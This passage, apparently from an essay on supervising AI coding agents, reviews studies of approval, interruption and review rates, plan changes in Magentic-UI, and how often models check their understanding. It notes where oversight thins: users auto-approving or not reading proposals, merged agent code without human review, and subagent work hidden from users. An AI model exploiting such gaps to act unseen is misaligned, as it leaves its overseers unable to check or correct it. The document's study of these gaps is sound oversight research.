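| The agent describes the change and its next step, then waits for approval | She knows that it has seen the new prices, and it has her approval for the new plan | Yes, if the description is right and she reads it |

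The agent should base its confirmation on the files as they are now. Merely repeating the plan would be like correctly reading back a wrong radio frequency. The agent should instead say that prices now include tax, that multiplying by 1.2 would charge the tax twice, and that it will therefore leave the total alone. Because the agent gets this from the file, it can also catch a change that the owner forgot to mention.

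The user could still edit the file again between reading the message and answering it. The harness can record which versions of the files the message describes and, if any of them has changed by the time she replies, ask her again. This doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

Asking for approval after every small edit would soon become tedious. A reasonable compromise is for the agent always to state what changed and what it will do next, but to wait for approval only when the plan changes. If the agent wrongly keeps the same plan, the owner still has a chance to object.

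### How often users approve, interrupt and review

People seem to supervise less closely as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports figures from Anthropic's study of Claude Code. New users approved all actions automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Interruptions also rose, from about 5 to 9 percent of work steps. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who disliked the tool probably stopped using it long before their 750th session, so the two groups may differ in more than experience.

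Users correct finished work far more often than they stop work in progress. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to publish their logs. About 69 percent of the data came from Claude Code. Users interrupted in 4.5 percent of turns and pushed back in another 45.7 percent, for example by correcting the agent or reporting that something had failed. The researchers used a language model for the labelling, after checking candidate models against human labels. The developers were early adopters, so other users may behave differently.

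The owner's situation in the example is plausible. In 33.9 percent of the sessions, the developer and the agent both wrote some of the code that the developer finally saved to the project. Users left out about 30 percent of the code that agents produced. An agent that does not recheck the files may therefore wrongly assume that its code is still there, though these figures do not show how often that happens.

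Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that a prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. If the agent's plan differs from the user's, the agent may therefore take many steps before the user finds out.

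Delegation makes an agent's work harder to follow. In 48 percent of the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, the agent passed at least one task to a subagent with its own context. The main agent receives only the subagent's final result, so it may lack the information to tell a user exactly what the subagent did.

High approval rates are difficult to interpret. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a newsletter article, cites a rate of 93 percent. A rate that high could mean that agents nearly always propose something sensible, or that users approve proposals without reading them.

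Some of the work that agents finish gets no recorded human review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 code changes that agents made and projects accepted in May and June 2026, and 44.3 percent had no human reviewer on GitHub, the site that hosts the projects. The sample is small, and somebody may have read the code without leaving a formal review.

### What happened when people shared tasks with an agent

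Mozannar and colleagues gave 12 people an hour with Magentic-UI and asked them to run three tasks at once, including ordering a pizza. The participants worked for a large technology company, according to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which appears to report on the same study.

Several participants praised the agent for following plans faithfully, but it was less reliable when users changed a plan during the work. Ten people tried this, with mixed success, and three were disappointed that the agent did not take up their changes. One of them complained that "it seemed like it had a set idea of what it wanted to do". This user had told the agent about the change, but that was not enough to make it drop the old plan.

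When returning to a task, four participants found it easy to understand what the agent had been doing and two found it hard. One of the two said it was difficult to go back after missing the moment. Three participants thought it excessive to have to approve a new plan after requesting the change. The repair in the shop example would annoy them for the same reason, unless the agent's message contained something they did not already know.

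The researchers also tested the system with simulated users on 162 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants. It answered 30.3 percent correctly when GPT-4o ran the agents without a user, and 51.9 percent when a second copy of GPT-4o played a user who had a human-written solution plan.

The agents asked the simulated user for help in 10 percent of tasks, so those requests could explain at most 10 of the 21.6 points gained. The rest presumably came from feedback on the plan and from tasks where the simulated user supplied the final answer, which happened 18 percent of the time. The experiment shows that a well-informed helper is valuable, but it gives little evidence of how well control passed back and forth. Mozannar and colleagues call the gain a lower bound because real users can step in at any time. But real users can also be away from their desks, and they rarely have a worked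 solution.

### How often models check their understanding

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), by Shaikh and colleagues, compared people with language models that wrote one side of existing conversations. The researchers counted acts that help establish understanding, such as clarifying questions and acknowledgements. GPT-3.5 asked 64.3 percent fewer follow-up questions than people on average, and 84.8 percent fewer clarifying questions in a set of teaching conversations. In emotional support conversations, GPT-4 also used significantly fewer of these acts than people did.

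GPT-3.5 and people also differed in when they used these acts, with agreement clearly better than chance in only three of nine comparisons. A model that asked more questions might therefore still ask them at the wrong moments.

Those models are now old, and today's agents have a tool for asking questions. Even so, Baumann and colleagues found that coding agents rarely stop to ask for clarification. *Measuring agent autonomy*, an unofficial summary of the Anthropic study that The Decoder covered, reports that Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. The two findings are compatible because users interrupt in only a small share of turns, so an agent could ask more often than that and still ask rarely. Neither finding shows how often the agent should have asked.

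Working from incomplete instructions still seems to be hard for coding agents. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) gave agents the same programming tasks in two forms, one with full instructions and one with a simulated user who revealed the requirements gradually. The user inspected the work and asked for revisions until the agent had all the requirements. The strongest models solved roughly half as many tasks in the second form, although they often found out most of what the user wanted. The test does not distinguish failures to ask questions from failures to revise code written too early.

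### Whether restating an instruction means following it

A model's correct restatement of an instruction, like a pilot's read-back, shows that the model received the instruction but doesn't guarantee that it will follow it. In the Magentic-UI study, the agent wrote out plans, which participants saw, and then failed to adapt them.

An instruction can also be lost after the model has restated it. When its context fills up, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed early instructions may be lost. A restatement from the start of a long session is therefore weak evidence of what the model will do at the end, and users can get better evidence by asking for another just before an important step.

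An experimenter could test how well restatements predict behaviour by giving agents the same instruction with and without a request to restate it, and counting how often they follow it in each condition. The trials should include long sessions and cases where following the instruction makes the task harder, because a restatement is least informative when the agent would have complied anyway.

The user does not have to rely on the model's understanding for the instructions that matter most. If the shop owner never wants the agent to change the price file, she can set a rule that makes the harness refuse any edit to it. The rule will not correct an agent that is wrong about the prices, but it will still block the edit.
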